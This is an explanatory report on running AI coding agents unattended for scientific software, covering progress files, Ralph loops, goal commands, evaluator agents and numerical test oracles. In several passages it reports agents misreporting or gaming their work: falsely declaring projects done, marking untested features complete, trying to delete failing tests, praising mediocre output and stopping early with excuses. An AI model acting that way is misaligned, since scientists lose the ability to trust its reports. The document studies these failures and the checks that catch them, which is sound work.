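# Long-running AI coding agents for scientific computing: progress files, test oracles and orchestration

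## Long-running coding agents and the scientific tasks they suit

A coding agent is a language model that reads and writes files, runs commands and acts on the results to complete a programming task. Most scientists who use one ask for a change, read the result, correct it and then ask for the next change. As models improved during 2025 and early 2026, it also became practical for a scientist to write down a goal, start the agent and check on it occasionally while it works for hours or days.

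*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) explains how an ordinary academic laboratory can work this way. Mishra-Sharma is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The running example is a cosmology program that Claude wrote over a few days while Mishra-Sharma followed its progress on a phone.

A scientist who approves every step can catch errors along the way. Once the scientist stops approving each step, automated checks and written records have to catch most errors instead. The main question about the resulting code is whether they do this well enough.

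### Why long tasks run in sessions

A language model carries nothing over from one use to the next. Everything it takes into account must fit in its context window, a limited amount of text that includes its instructions, the files it has opened, and the commands it has run with their output. An agent working in a loop adds more text with every step, as Anthropic notes in a post on managing context, so a long task eventually fills the window.

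For this reason, a task of several days runs as a series of sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it starts without memory of earlier runs unless the agent reads records of them. Sessions also end when the computer crashes, the time allowance on a shared machine runs out, or the agent stops on its own. The agent in the cosmology project needed several restarts, according to Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of Mishra-Sharma's post.

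The harness is the software and files around a model that give it tools, instructions, memory and feedback. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also includes in the term the limits on what the agent may do and the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code without affecting the rest of the machine. Orchestration means the rules and programs that start, restart, divide and coordinate the work of one or more agents.

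A harness can extend a session by replacing older parts of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. For example, the summary may omit a sign convention that the agent chose on Monday, causing a bug on Wednesday. Anthropic's hosted agent service therefore stores the log of events outside the context window, where the harness can fetch any part of it.

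When a task is split across sessions, the agent needs a memory that outlasts each session, usually a file of notes. It also needs a measure of progress, because it cannot tell from half-finished code how much work remains or whether the existing code is right. Finally, something has to send the agent back to work when it stops too soon.

Anthropic's engineers saw corresponding failures in practice. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of one of the company's engineering posts, some agents attempted too much at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken, undocumented code. In later sessions, agents saw that some work was done and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), said the underlying problem is that agents lose their memory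 with each new context window.

### What makes a task well scoped

Occasional oversight suits only tasks whose deliverable can be specified before the run starts, because nobody will be available to clarify what the scientist meant. In the cosmology project, the deliverable was a new program with all the features of an existing one, plus one extra property.

The agent must also be able to check its own success by running a test oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. The most convenient oracle for scientific work is a reference implementation, an existing trusted program whose output the new program must match. Mishra-Sharma also mentions existing test suites and clearly quantifiable objectives.

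Finally, mistakes have to be recoverable. If the agent spends a night on a bad idea, the researcher should lose only that night and the computing time, and still have the previous day's code. A numerical program in its own directory easily meets this condition, but a task in which the agent steers a telescope or edits the only copy of a dataset does not.

Mishra-Sharma names three kinds of work that fit. One is reimplementing a numerical solver, a program that computes approximate solutions to equations, usually to add a property that the existing version lacks. In the cosmology project, Claude reimplemented a Boltzmann solver, which follows light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe and predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. The new version had to be differentiable, meaning that it can also compute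 how its output changes with each input. This lets cosmologists fit their models to survey data much faster. The established solver, CLASS, provided reference results for comparison.

Another suitable task is converting old scientific software, often in Fortran, to a modern language. *AI Agent for Reverse-Engineering Legacy Finite-Difference Code and Translating to Devito* (2026) gives the reasons for doing so. Weather prediction, climate simulation and nuclear safety analysis still depend on large Fortran programs. These programs are increasingly hard to adapt to graphics processors and other current hardware, and the number of experienced Fortran developers is shrinking. The old program serves as both the agent's specification and its test oracle. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), researchers froze one version of MESA, a widely used suite for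 simulating the evolution of stars, and set an agent system to rewrite 13 of its module directories, containing 139,414 lines of Fortran, in Rust.

*Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization* (2026) describes converting a Fortran program to C++ one subroutine at a time. Each new C++ routine came with a bridge that let the remaining Fortran call it, so the partly converted program could be built and tested at every point. This matters for unattended work because faults show up soon after the agent introduces them, when there is little new code to search.

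The remaining kind of work is debugging a large codebase against a reference implementation. Suppose a calculation has sixteen stages, one of them faulty, and its results disagree with the reference. The agent compares the intermediate values of both programs after stage eight. If they differ, the fault is in the first eight stages; otherwise it is in the last eight. The agent then halves the remaining stages in the same way, and finds the faulty one after four comparisons in total. This procedure is tedious for a person and needs little judgement, so it suits an agent left running overnight.

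No existing program can supply a reference answer to an open research question, such as why the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Some answers can be checked without being known in advance. A proof checker, for example, can recognise a valid proof of an open mathematical conjecture. But many scientific questions have no equivalent check, or only a slow and expensive one such as a new experiment.

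Recent measurements suggest that this distinction affects how well models perform. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, even though the models' other abilities kept improving quickly. A likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the solution. Models are therefore often strongest at the tasks that are easiest to supervise from a distance. METR's example comes from AI research, however, and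 the gap may be wider or narrower in the natural sciences.

### How scientific code differs from other software

A reference implementation is hard to match exactly because two correct numerical programs rarely print identical numbers. Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> gives 10<sup>16</sup> again, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 10<sup>16</sup> then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A new program that performs the same sums in a different order can therefore differ from the old one without containing any mistake. Many methods also approach their answer by repeated refinement, and two programs that stop at different points will disagree slightly. *Mathematical Software*, a survey of the field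 from 2000, calls deciding when to stop a difficult practical problem.

Tests of numerical code accept a tolerance, the largest numerical difference from the expected value that still counts as a pass. Correct code fails if the tolerance is too tight, and real errors pass if it is too loose. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic literature review, reports that developers find it difficult to choose a suitable tolerance.

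Recent agent projects have differed widely in how closely they require new code to match the original. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) describes translating a land-surface model from Fortran, with each module's outputs required to agree with the original to within one part in ten thousand. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026), on the quantum chemistry program GAMESS, is much stricter and requires the modernised code to reproduce the original's results exactly, down to energies of twelve digits. The paper argues that a plausible wrong answer can pass an ordinary test suite but will not match twelve digits. That standard was reasonable because the new code stayed in Fortran and kept the original's numerical behaviour. A program that uses a different numerical method could not meet it.

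Scientific programs also tend to run in coupled stages. Anthropic's February version of the post gives an example from the Boltzmann solver. An early stage computes recombination, the period when electrons and nuclei joined into atoms and light began to travel freely. A subtle error there shifts the visibility function, which describes when the light last scattered. That shift changes the scale below which the pattern in the microwave background blurs out. The final curve is then slightly wrong, and the error may show up far from the stage that contains the mistake.

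This affects how to organise the work. In another Anthropic project, Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. Mishra-Sharma observes that many agents could work on the compiler in parallel, whereas the solver suited a single agent that worked through the chain in order and called on helpers when needed.

The hardest difference from ordinary software is that the correct output is often unknown. Developers testing ordinary software typically know what output to expect, but *Testing Scientific Software* notes that researchers write some programs to find answers that nobody has yet. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) cites case studies of five computational projects, which concluded that it is "often difficult, or even impossible" to establish the right result beforehand,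 a difficulty specialists call the oracle problem.

A reference implementation only partly solves the oracle problem. Matching it shows that the new program behaves like the old one, including any errors, but not that either program follows the underlying theory correctly. The two main Boltzmann solvers, CLASS and CAMB, typically agree to about 0.1%, so a new solver that differs from CLASS by that much could be as good as either. Two correct solvers can also produce different intermediate values if they use different gauges, which are choices of coordinates. Claude got gauge conventions wrong during the project, a mistake that Mishra-Sharma thought a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

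Testing habits in research software make this harder. *Testing Scientific Software* found that scientific developers did not commonly test small units of code separately, and that some programs had no automated tests for regressions (new faults in something that worked before). Developers often tested a program only on the problem they first wrote it for. The review predates coding agents, but so does much of the code that scientists now want to convert. An agent that takes over such a program may have a trusted reference to run but hardly any tests.

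### Version control and shared clusters

Git is one of two ordinary research computing tools that make unattended runs manageable. It is a version control system, a program that records the history of a set of files. Each recorded state, or commit, has a short message describing the change, and a developer can return to any earlier commit. Pushing a commit copies it to another machine, such as a server of the code-hosting site GitHub.

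Mishra-Sharma recommends that the agent commit and push after every meaningful unit of work, and never commit code that breaks passing tests. The scientist can then follow the run from anywhere, and little work is lost if the machine stops. Git also makes most mistakes recoverable, but it cannot restore untracked data that an agent deleted, and the history does not show which of several hundred commits introduced a wrong equation.

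The other tool is the job scheduler. Universities usually run their large computers as clusters, groups of connected machines that many researchers share. To run a program, a user submits a job, a script that specifies which hardware the program needs and for how long, and the scheduler starts it when a suitable machine becomes free.

Mishra-Sharma's example script requests one graphics processor for 48 hours from SLURM, a widely used scheduler. The script starts the agent inside tmux, which keeps a terminal running after the user disconnects, so the scientist can give instructions, close the laptop and reconnect later. SLURM ends the job after 48 hours whether or not the agent has finished, so a week-long project on a cluster has to be able to resume after interruptions even if the agent's context window never fills.

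### What agents can do in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how well models handle long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the time a human expert would need, not the agent's running time. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the cosmology solver. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

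According to Mishra-Sharma, the solver would have taken a researcher months or even years. That is far more than 12 hours, but the two figures are compatible because the project was a series of smaller steps with checks against CLASS along the way, a person restarted the agent several times, and the finished solver was not accurate enough everywhere for production use.

Agents have improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. By October, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes'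 *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures cover AI research at one company, and results in numerical physics may differ.

Several of the best-documented scientific projects used Opus 4.6 or other models from before the autumn of 2026, and some of the weaknesses they recorded may already be gone. Anthropic's engineers, for example, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached the limit of its context window, so they made their harness clear the context and start afresh. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the tendency had disappeared and the resets were no longer needed.

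## How an unattended run is set up: instructions, progress files and loops

Much of the work on an unattended run happens before it starts. Mishra-Sharma advises scientists to spend most of their time on the instructions. The rest of the set-up for the cosmology solver is a few text files and standard command-line tools.

### The plan and the instruction file

The scientist first works out a plan in conversation with the agent. For the cosmology solver, Mishra-Sharma wrote down the goals, including agreement with CLASS to 0.1% in the main scientific outputs, then revised the plan with Claude until it looked satisfactory. An early version of the plan contained design decisions from a first attempt at writing the solver, which suggests that a short trial before the long run is worthwhile.

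The plan goes into an instruction file, which contains goals and rules that the agent reads in every session. In Claude Code, this file is CLAUDE.md in the project's top directory, and Claude Code keeps it in the context window. The agent can edit the file as it works, for example to correct a design decision that turned out badly. It can also change its own goals this way, so a scientist who checks in should look at the file's Git history.

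Mistakes in the plan do a lot of damage because the agent builds on them for days. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes how Geoffrey Huntley used an unattended agent to create a programming language called CURSED. After a month, Huntley noticed that the specification defined one keyword twice, for two conflicting purposes, which had wasted a lot of the agent's time. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes a productivity app for which one agent wrote the specifications and another wrote the code. Dex read neither at first. The app was poor, and the specifications turned out to be far from what Dex wanted.

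The wording of rules can matter too. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer describes an agent that tried to remove failing tests. The developer had found that models often ignore rules phrased as "don't" or "never". The problem stopped after the developer added a line to CLAUDE.md saying that losing test coverage is worse than a failing test. One person's experience can't establish which wordings work in general, but it does show that an agent may ignore a rule in an instruction file, so anything essential needs a check that the agent can't skip.

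### The progress file

A progress file is a running record of status, results and failed attempts that later sessions read. In the cosmology project it was called CHANGELOG.md, and Claude was told in the instruction file to keep it up to date. Mishra-Sharma suggests including the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, tables of accuracy at key checkpoints, and known limitations.

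Failed approaches are the easiest of these to lose, because the code contains only what worked. In Mishra-Sharma's sample entry, the agent tried Tsit5 on one set of equations, found the system too stiff and switched to Kvaerno5. Both methods solve ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which describe how quantities change, by advancing in small steps. A system is stiff when it contains a process much faster than the changes the scientist wants to follow.

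A simple example is dy/dt = −1000y, whose solution falls almost to zero within a hundredth of a second. An explicit method calculates the next value from the current rate of change. In the simplest version, with a step of length h, the next value is (1 − 1000h) times the current one. If h is 0.01, that factor is −9, so the computed value grows ninefold in magnitude with every step while the true solution approaches zero. The step must stay below 0.002 for the whole calculation, even long after the solution has become flat.

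An implicit method instead uses the rate of change at the end of the step. The next value is then the current one divided by (1 + 1000h), so it shrinks at any step length h, but the program has to solve an equation at every step. Tsit5 is a more accurate explicit method with the same kind of limit, and Kvaerno5 is implicit. The cosmology equations are stiff because light in the early universe scattered off electrons far faster than the large-scale patterns evolved.

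If a later session finds Kvaerno5 in the code with no note about it, replacing it with an explicit method may look sensible, because each Kvaerno5 step is slow. The agent may then spend hours rediscovering the problem. The reason for the failure is also worth recording. If the group later needs only a period in which the equations are not stiff, an agent that knows the reason can tell that Tsit5 is worth another try.

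In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic recommended a similar record, a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up, which fixes it applied and whether they worked. They paired it with a general description of the project and its files. Huntley also has the agent explain next to each test why the test matters. Without that explanation, an agent that finds a failing test in a later session can't tell whether to fix the code, change the test or delete it.

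### Commits, tests and the cluster job

The rule to commit after every meaningful unit of work also goes into CLAUDE.md, along with the command to run before each commit, `pytest tests/ -x -q`. Pytest runs a Python project's tests. The `-x` option stops it at the first failure, and `-q` shortens its report, which saves room in the context window. Mishra-Sharma also told Claude to keep writing new tests against CLASS. To enforce this testing, a scientist can add a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit and that can block the commit if a test fails.

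On a cluster, a short job script starts the agent. Mishra-Sharma's script requests the machine for 48 hours, enters the project directory, activates the project's Python environment and opens a detached tmux terminal running Claude Code. The last line makes the script wait, because the command that opens the terminal returns at once and the scheduler would end the job when the script finished. Nothing in the script ends the wait early, so if the agent stops on the first evening, the machine stays reserved and idle until someone notices or the 48 hours run out.

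The script gives the agent no task, so the scientist connects to the terminal, tells the agent to read CHANGELOG.md and pick up the next task, and disconnects. To redirect the agent later, the scientist can reconnect, edit the instruction file, or ask a second copy of Claude Code on a laptop to log in to the cluster and make the change.

### Three sessions of an invented project

Suppose an atmospheric chemistry group has an old Fortran program that calculates how the concentrations of forty gases change over a day. Some gases react within a second and others last for years, so the equations are stiff. The group wants a differentiable Python version and specifies in the instruction file that its results must agree with the Fortran program's to within 0.1%.

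In the first session, the agent reads the instruction file and finds no progress file. It runs the Fortran program for a summer day at a middle latitude and saves the output as a reference. It translates the chemical reactions, tries the Tsit5 solver and finds that one simulated day takes over an hour. With Kvaerno5, the same day takes 20 seconds. The agent writes tests, commits the code, and starts a progress file that records both run times and notes that the reactions driven by sunlight are still missing. Then its context window fills up.

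The second session reads both files and the recent Git messages, runs the tests to confirm that the code still works, and adds the sunlight reactions. Ozone comes out 4% too high near sunset. The agent compares intermediate values and finds that the Fortran program allows for the curvature of the atmosphere when the sun is low, while the new code assumes a flat one. It corrects this, and the largest error falls to 0.06%. While looking for ways to make the program faster, it reads the note on Tsit5 and leaves the method alone. It commits its work shortly before the 48 hours run out. The progress file now looks like this:

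```
STATUS     Gas reactions and sunlight reactions done. Next: speed.
ACCURACY   Largest error in any gas, against Fortran:
             middle latitude, summer    0.06%
FAILED     Tsit5. System too stiff, over 1 hour per simulated day.
             Kvaerno5 takes 20 seconds.
LIMITS     None known.
```

The scientist reads this on a phone, sees that the accuracy table has only one row, and adds the tropics and the polar winter to the instruction file. The third session starts in a new cluster job. The agent reads the changed instructions, runs the two new cases and finds a 7% error in the polar winter, because the new code lets in some sunlight even when the sun stays below the horizon all day. It fixes this, adds both cases to the tests so that later changes can't undo the fix unnoticed, and adds two rows to the table.

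The progress file kept the second session from repeating a failed experiment. It also contained a false statement, "None known", which a third session without new instructions would probably have accepted. The scientist caught the problem without knowing the code, by noticing what was missing from the table.

### Anthropic's initializer design

Anthropic had described a more elaborate system for web applications in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, published in November 2025. It reports that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with automatic compaction, could not build a production-quality web application from a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat site. The engineers therefore gave the first session a special prompt. They called this session the initializer agent and all later ones coding agents, although only the opening prompt differed.

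The initializer prepares files for the coding agents that run after it, which all follow the same routine. Each part of this setup addresses a failure the engineers had seen.

| Part of the design | What it involves | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Over 200 features, all marked as failing at first | A later session sees a half-built application and declares the project finished |
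| One feature at a time | Each session picks the most important unfinished feature | The agent attempts everything at once and runs out of context halfway |
| Progress log and Git history | Each session reads both at the start and updates both at the end | The next session has to guess what happened |
| Start-up script | One command starts the application | Every session spends time working out how to run it |
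| Basic test at the start | The agent checks that the main functions still work | The agent builds new features on broken code |
| Test in a real browser | The agent marks a feature as passing only after using it as a person would | The agent marks a feature as complete when it does not work |

Each entry in the feature list contains a description, the steps for checking it and a field called `passes`, which starts as false. The prompt tells coding agents to change only that field and strongly warns them against removing or editing tests. The engineers stored the list as JSON because the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file inappropriately than a Markdown file, but the format does not prevent such edits.

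Testing in a browser greatly improved the results because the agent found bugs it had missed when reading the code. But the agent could not see one type of pop-up window through the browser tool, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs.

A solver project could use the same design with a list of physical quantities and parameter ranges, each marked as failing until it matches the reference. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* suggests that some of its lessons probably apply to scientific research, but its evidence comes from web development. Wilson said in the later talk with Prabaker that a long list made at the start could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. In science, a feature list should therefore specify the results to match and leave the numerical method open.

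### The Ralph loop

Mishra-Sharma reports that models sometimes stop partway through a long task and give an excuse, such as that it is getting late and they should continue tomorrow. A Ralph loop addresses this by sending the agent back to work when it stops or says it has finished. Huntley named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*, and published it in July 2025.

In its original form, the loop is a single line of Bash that repeatedly gives the agent the same prompt file. Each pass starts a new session with an empty context window. The agent reads the specifications and a list of remaining work, chooses the most important item, completes only that item, runs the tests, updates the list and commits. Huntley uses the word "backpressure" for anything that automatically rejects bad code, including tests, compilers and type checkers. These checks need to be fast because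 the agent runs them on every pass.

The technique is simple but needs close attention. Huntley watched the list of remaining work closely, threw it out several times and had the agent write a new one. Claude tended to write placeholder code instead of full implementations. It also sometimes failed to find an existing function and wrote a second version of it. Some mornings the code no longer compiled, and Huntley had to decide whether to return to an earlier commit or write new prompts to fix the current code. A loop that runs too long can also add unwanted features. Dex recalls Huntley describing one that added support for post-quantum cryptography.

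Anthropic released its own version as a Claude Code plugin in December 2025. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* explains that the plugin resends the original prompt using a stop hook, a small program that runs whenever the agent tries to end its work. The work stays in one session, so the context window is not cleared on each pass. Dex objected that this misses the technique's main point, which is to divide the work into small pieces with independent context windows.

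In Mishra-Sharma's example, the prompt tells Claude to keep working until the solver is accurate to 0.1% across the entire parameter range. The command also sets a limit of 20 iterations and a completion phrase, "DONE", either of which stops the loop. The limit caps the cost if the agent never succeeds. Cursor Directory's *Ralph Loop*, which describes a version for the code editor Cursor, warns that the loop runs indefinitely if it has neither a limit nor a completion phrase.

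The loop searches the agent's output for the phrase and does not measure the solver's accuracy. "DONE" therefore reflects only the agent's own judgment of its work, whether it comes after one iteration or twenty. Asking again still has some value, since Mishra-Sharma finds that an agent will often admit that the work falls short and continue.

The phrase is evidence only if it depends on an outside check. For the solver, a script could run both programs at a fixed set of parameters, find the largest difference and report success only if it is below 0.1%. The agent should not be able to edit the script or choose the parameters. According to Anthropic's documentation, a stop hook in Claude Code can run such a script directly. The loop then ends based on the script's result rather than the agent's opinion.

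### Who decides that the work is finished

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a `/goal` command to their coding agents. The user states a condition, and the agent keeps working towards it. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the command in OpenAI's Codex to 30 April, with general release on 21 May. Anthropic added its version to Claude Code in May. The two products differ in what judges whether the condition holds.

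In Codex, the working model judges whether its goal is complete. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model must compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results or changed files, before marking the goal complete. Believing that the work is probably done is not enough. If the budget runs out first, Codex stops, summarises its progress and leaves the goal incomplete. If an automatic turn uses no tools, Codex does not start another, which prevents the agent from looping indefinitely without acting. These rules are much stricter than requiring the model only to type "DONE", but the model still audits its own work.

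According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends the stopping condition and the conversation so far to a second, small and fast model after each turn. This model decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet, and gives a short reason that guides the next turn if work continues. It cannot run commands or open files, so if Claude tests a solver at one set of parameters and reports that all tests pass, the second model must rely on that report.

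Anthropic therefore recommends writing a condition that the agent's visible output can show has been met, and stating how to check it and what must not change. A good condition for the solver might require that the comparison script print the largest error for each of 50 parameter sets, that all 50 errors be below 0.1%, and that Git show no changes to the tests. The evaluator would then read the measured errors instead of the agent's summary of them. The condition could also tell the agent to stop after 20 turns. Setting a goal doesn't change Claude Code's permission settings, so an unattended run also needs settings that let it proceed without approval.

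A goal can allow for scientific tasks that have no complete check. OpenAI used Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on neural networks that choose trading strategies to limit financial risk. The goal asked for a report that separated reproduced results from approximate ones and from claims that Codex could not test. Codex recalculated a reference price and retrained several networks, but it could not repeat the work exactly because the original random seeds and training data were unavailable. If the goal had accepted only success, an agent would have had to run until its budget ended or overstate its result.

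Vaughan warns that the longer an agent runs without supervision, the harder it is to verify what it did. A better stopping rule does not solve this, because it checks only the final state, and the agent may have made hundreds of changes before reaching it.

### Summarising the context or starting afresh

The original Ralph loop and Anthropic's plugin reflect two general approaches to long tasks. Compaction summarizes the conversation so that the same session can continue. With a context reset, the harness clears the context window and starts a new session from the files the last one left.

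Compaction is simpler than a reset and preserves continuity. Codex depends on it for long tasks, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. But each summary loses information, and Prabaker and Wilson note that summaries can drift over time. A reset avoids this accumulated loss. Huntley prefers fresh sessions because output quality falls as the context window fills, and he accepts the waste of reloading the same specifications on every pass. But a new session has only the information the last one wrote down.

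A reset also suits scientific projects because the files that carry the work forward are in Git, where the scientist can read and correct them, as in the invented chemistry project. A summary inside a running session is harder to inspect. An agent that relies on compaction can still keep a progress file, and will need one if the cluster job ends.

Anthropic's engineers used resets to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, a tendency they call context anxiety. Anthropic's *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* (2026) reports that compaction alone had not been enough because it did not give the session a clean start. Resets worked, but they made the setup more complex, added text to process and lengthened runs.

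### Planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, published in March 2026, also addresses Anthropic's finding that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. The post describes a harness of three agents with separate jobs.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would spread through all the later work. The generator writes the code. The evaluator opens the finished application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and grades it against fixed criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the generator has to try again.

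In the first version, the generator worked in sprints, building one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator could object that the tests were too weak. The two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". One contract, for the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria. Prabaker and Wilson also tried showing the evaluator the generator's record of its work, but preferred a structured handoff because the full record could give the evaluator the generator's mistaken confidence.

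Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent on the request for the game maker. The single agent produced something that looked plausible, but the game's characters did not respond to the keyboard. Prabaker and Wilson report that the harness took about six hours and $200 and produced a game that people could play. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's. This was one comparison on one task, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra computing. A fairer test would have given the single agent the same budget.

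The evaluator also performed poorly at first. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from their own, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. Using a second model makes it easier to build scepticism into the system, but someone still has to compare the evaluator's judgements with human ones.

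Parts of the harness soon became unnecessary. The engineer had already replaced resets with compaction for Claude Opus 4.5. (In the talk with Wilson, Prabaker instead placed this change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.) With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. Because newer models can fetch what they need, Cursor similarly removed most of the background material that its coding agent used to load at the start of each session.

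Anthropic's engineer first cut the harness back drastically but could not match the original results, so the engineer then removed one part at a time to find out which ones were needed. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built a less complete application without it. The engineer also kept the evaluator but moved its main check to the end of the build. The evaluator was worth using only for work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

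In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users could not move clips along the timeline. It could not judge the music, because Claude cannot hear. An evaluator that can run a numerical solver but has no correct values to compare with has much the same limitation.

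## Test oracles for numerical software in theory

This limitation predates coding agents. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Elaine Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if working out the correct output is impractical. A climate model that forecasts the year 2100 is an example.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys how testers cope with the difficulty of telling whether a program's output is correct. It compares every oracle with a hypothetical one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. Checking only that a program doesn't crash is complete, because correct programs don't crash, but it is far from sound.

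In an unattended run, an unsound oracle lets the agent commit wrong code and build on it for days. An incomplete oracle rejects correct code, and the agent may keep changing that code until the test passes.

Scientists rarely have a formal specification to test against, so they use other sources of information, such as a second program, an earlier version, a law of physics or their own judgement. *Testing Scientific Software* lists nine such methods, each with known limitations. Its literature search, which ended in January 2013, found no empirical study of how well the most widely used methods detect subtle faults.

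### Relative error and tolerance

Most numerical oracles compare two numbers. The relative error is the difference between them as a fraction of the expected value:

relative error = |computed − expected| / |expected|

If the expected value is 0.1089 and the program computes 0.1088, the relative error is about 0.09%, which is within a tolerance of 0.1%. Relative error is convenient when a program's outputs range over many orders of magnitude, because one tolerance works for all of them.

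A relative tolerance is too strict near zero, where a harmless rounding difference can be many times larger than the expected value. Tests therefore often accept a result if it differs from the expected value by less than a small absolute allowance plus the relative tolerance times the expected value. The allowance has to suit the data. The default in `allclose`, a comparison function in the Python library NumPy, is 10<sup>−8</sup>, so a chemistry program that reports zero for a gas with a true concentration of 10<sup>−12</sup> would pass.

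A tighter tolerance makes an oracle more nearly sound but less nearly complete. *Testing Scientific Software* cites an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which tightening the tolerance revealed more faults. It also cites work by Clune and colleagues, who divided an algorithm into small steps and tested each one separately. This gave rounding errors less opportunity to build up, which allows tighter tolerances.

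### Expected values and reference programs

The simplest oracle is a list of inputs with their correct outputs. Somebody must know those outputs, and the list covers only the cases its writer thought of. A regression test takes its expected values from an earlier version of the program. It catches errors introduced later but treats any error in the earlier version as correct.

A reference implementation can supply expected values for any input that both programs accept. The history of CLASS, the reference for Claude's cosmology solver, shows how much such a comparison can reveal. *The Cosmic Linear Anisotropy Solving System (CLASS) I* (2011) points out that without an up-to-date independent program, cosmologists could calibrate CAMB only "with respect to itself", even though they believed that their Boltzmann solvers were accurate to 0.1%.

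Lesgourgues (2011), in *The Cosmic Linear Anisotropy Solving System (CLASS) III*, compared CAMB and CLASS at very high precision. Both programs mainly produce spectra, curves that give the strength of the pattern in the microwave background at each angular scale. CAMB's temperature spectrum stopped changing as Lesgourgues raised its accuracy settings, which normally suggests that a calculation has converged, but it still differed from CLASS's spectrum by about 0.7% at the largest angular scales.

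The accuracy settings did not control every numerical parameter. For example, CAMB always calculated the visibility function from 10,000 points. After Lesgourgues raised this number to 100,000 and refined other settings, the two temperature spectra agreed to about 0.01% at almost every scale. CAMB's results had been stable but misleading, and only a comparison with an independent program's results revealed the problem.

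The comparison could miss some errors. Both programs calculated recombination with RECFAST (CLASS used a translated version), so a mistake in RECFAST would have affected both equally. Lesgourgues also compared the programs at only one fiducial point, the standard set of input parameters at which scientists usually test a code. The paper argues that precision should hardly vary within the small range that observations allow. That is a reasonable assumption for two programs written separately from the same equations, but it is less safe for a new program whose author adjusted it until it matched at that point.

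Independence is therefore the most important property to check in a reference. *Testing Scientific Software* cites an experiment in which even separately written programs failed in the same way. According to the documentation of Nalu, a fluid-flow solver, comparison between codes is not rigorous because the other code has numerical errors too. A second implementation is also often hard to obtain, and *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* adds that disagreements between implementations can be hard to interpret. For chaotic systems such as the weather, two correct programs soon produce different results, so testers have to compare statistics over many runs.

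### Checks that need no correct answer

Some oracles test a property that any correct answer must have. A self-consistency check applies a program to its own result. For instance, if a simulation has reached a steady state, restarting it from that state should change nothing. This check, called a fixed-point test, needs neither an expected value nor a second program. But a program with the wrong equations can also settle into a steady state and pass the test.

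Conservation laws work in a similar way. In the invented atmospheric chemistry project, reactions move nitrogen atoms from one gas to another but never create or destroy them. A test can add up the nitrogen in all forty gases and check that the total stays constant. This catches a reaction that consumes two atoms and produces one, but it misses a reaction that runs ten times too fast, because the total is still right. The test is also worthless if the program rescales its results to the correct total after every step.

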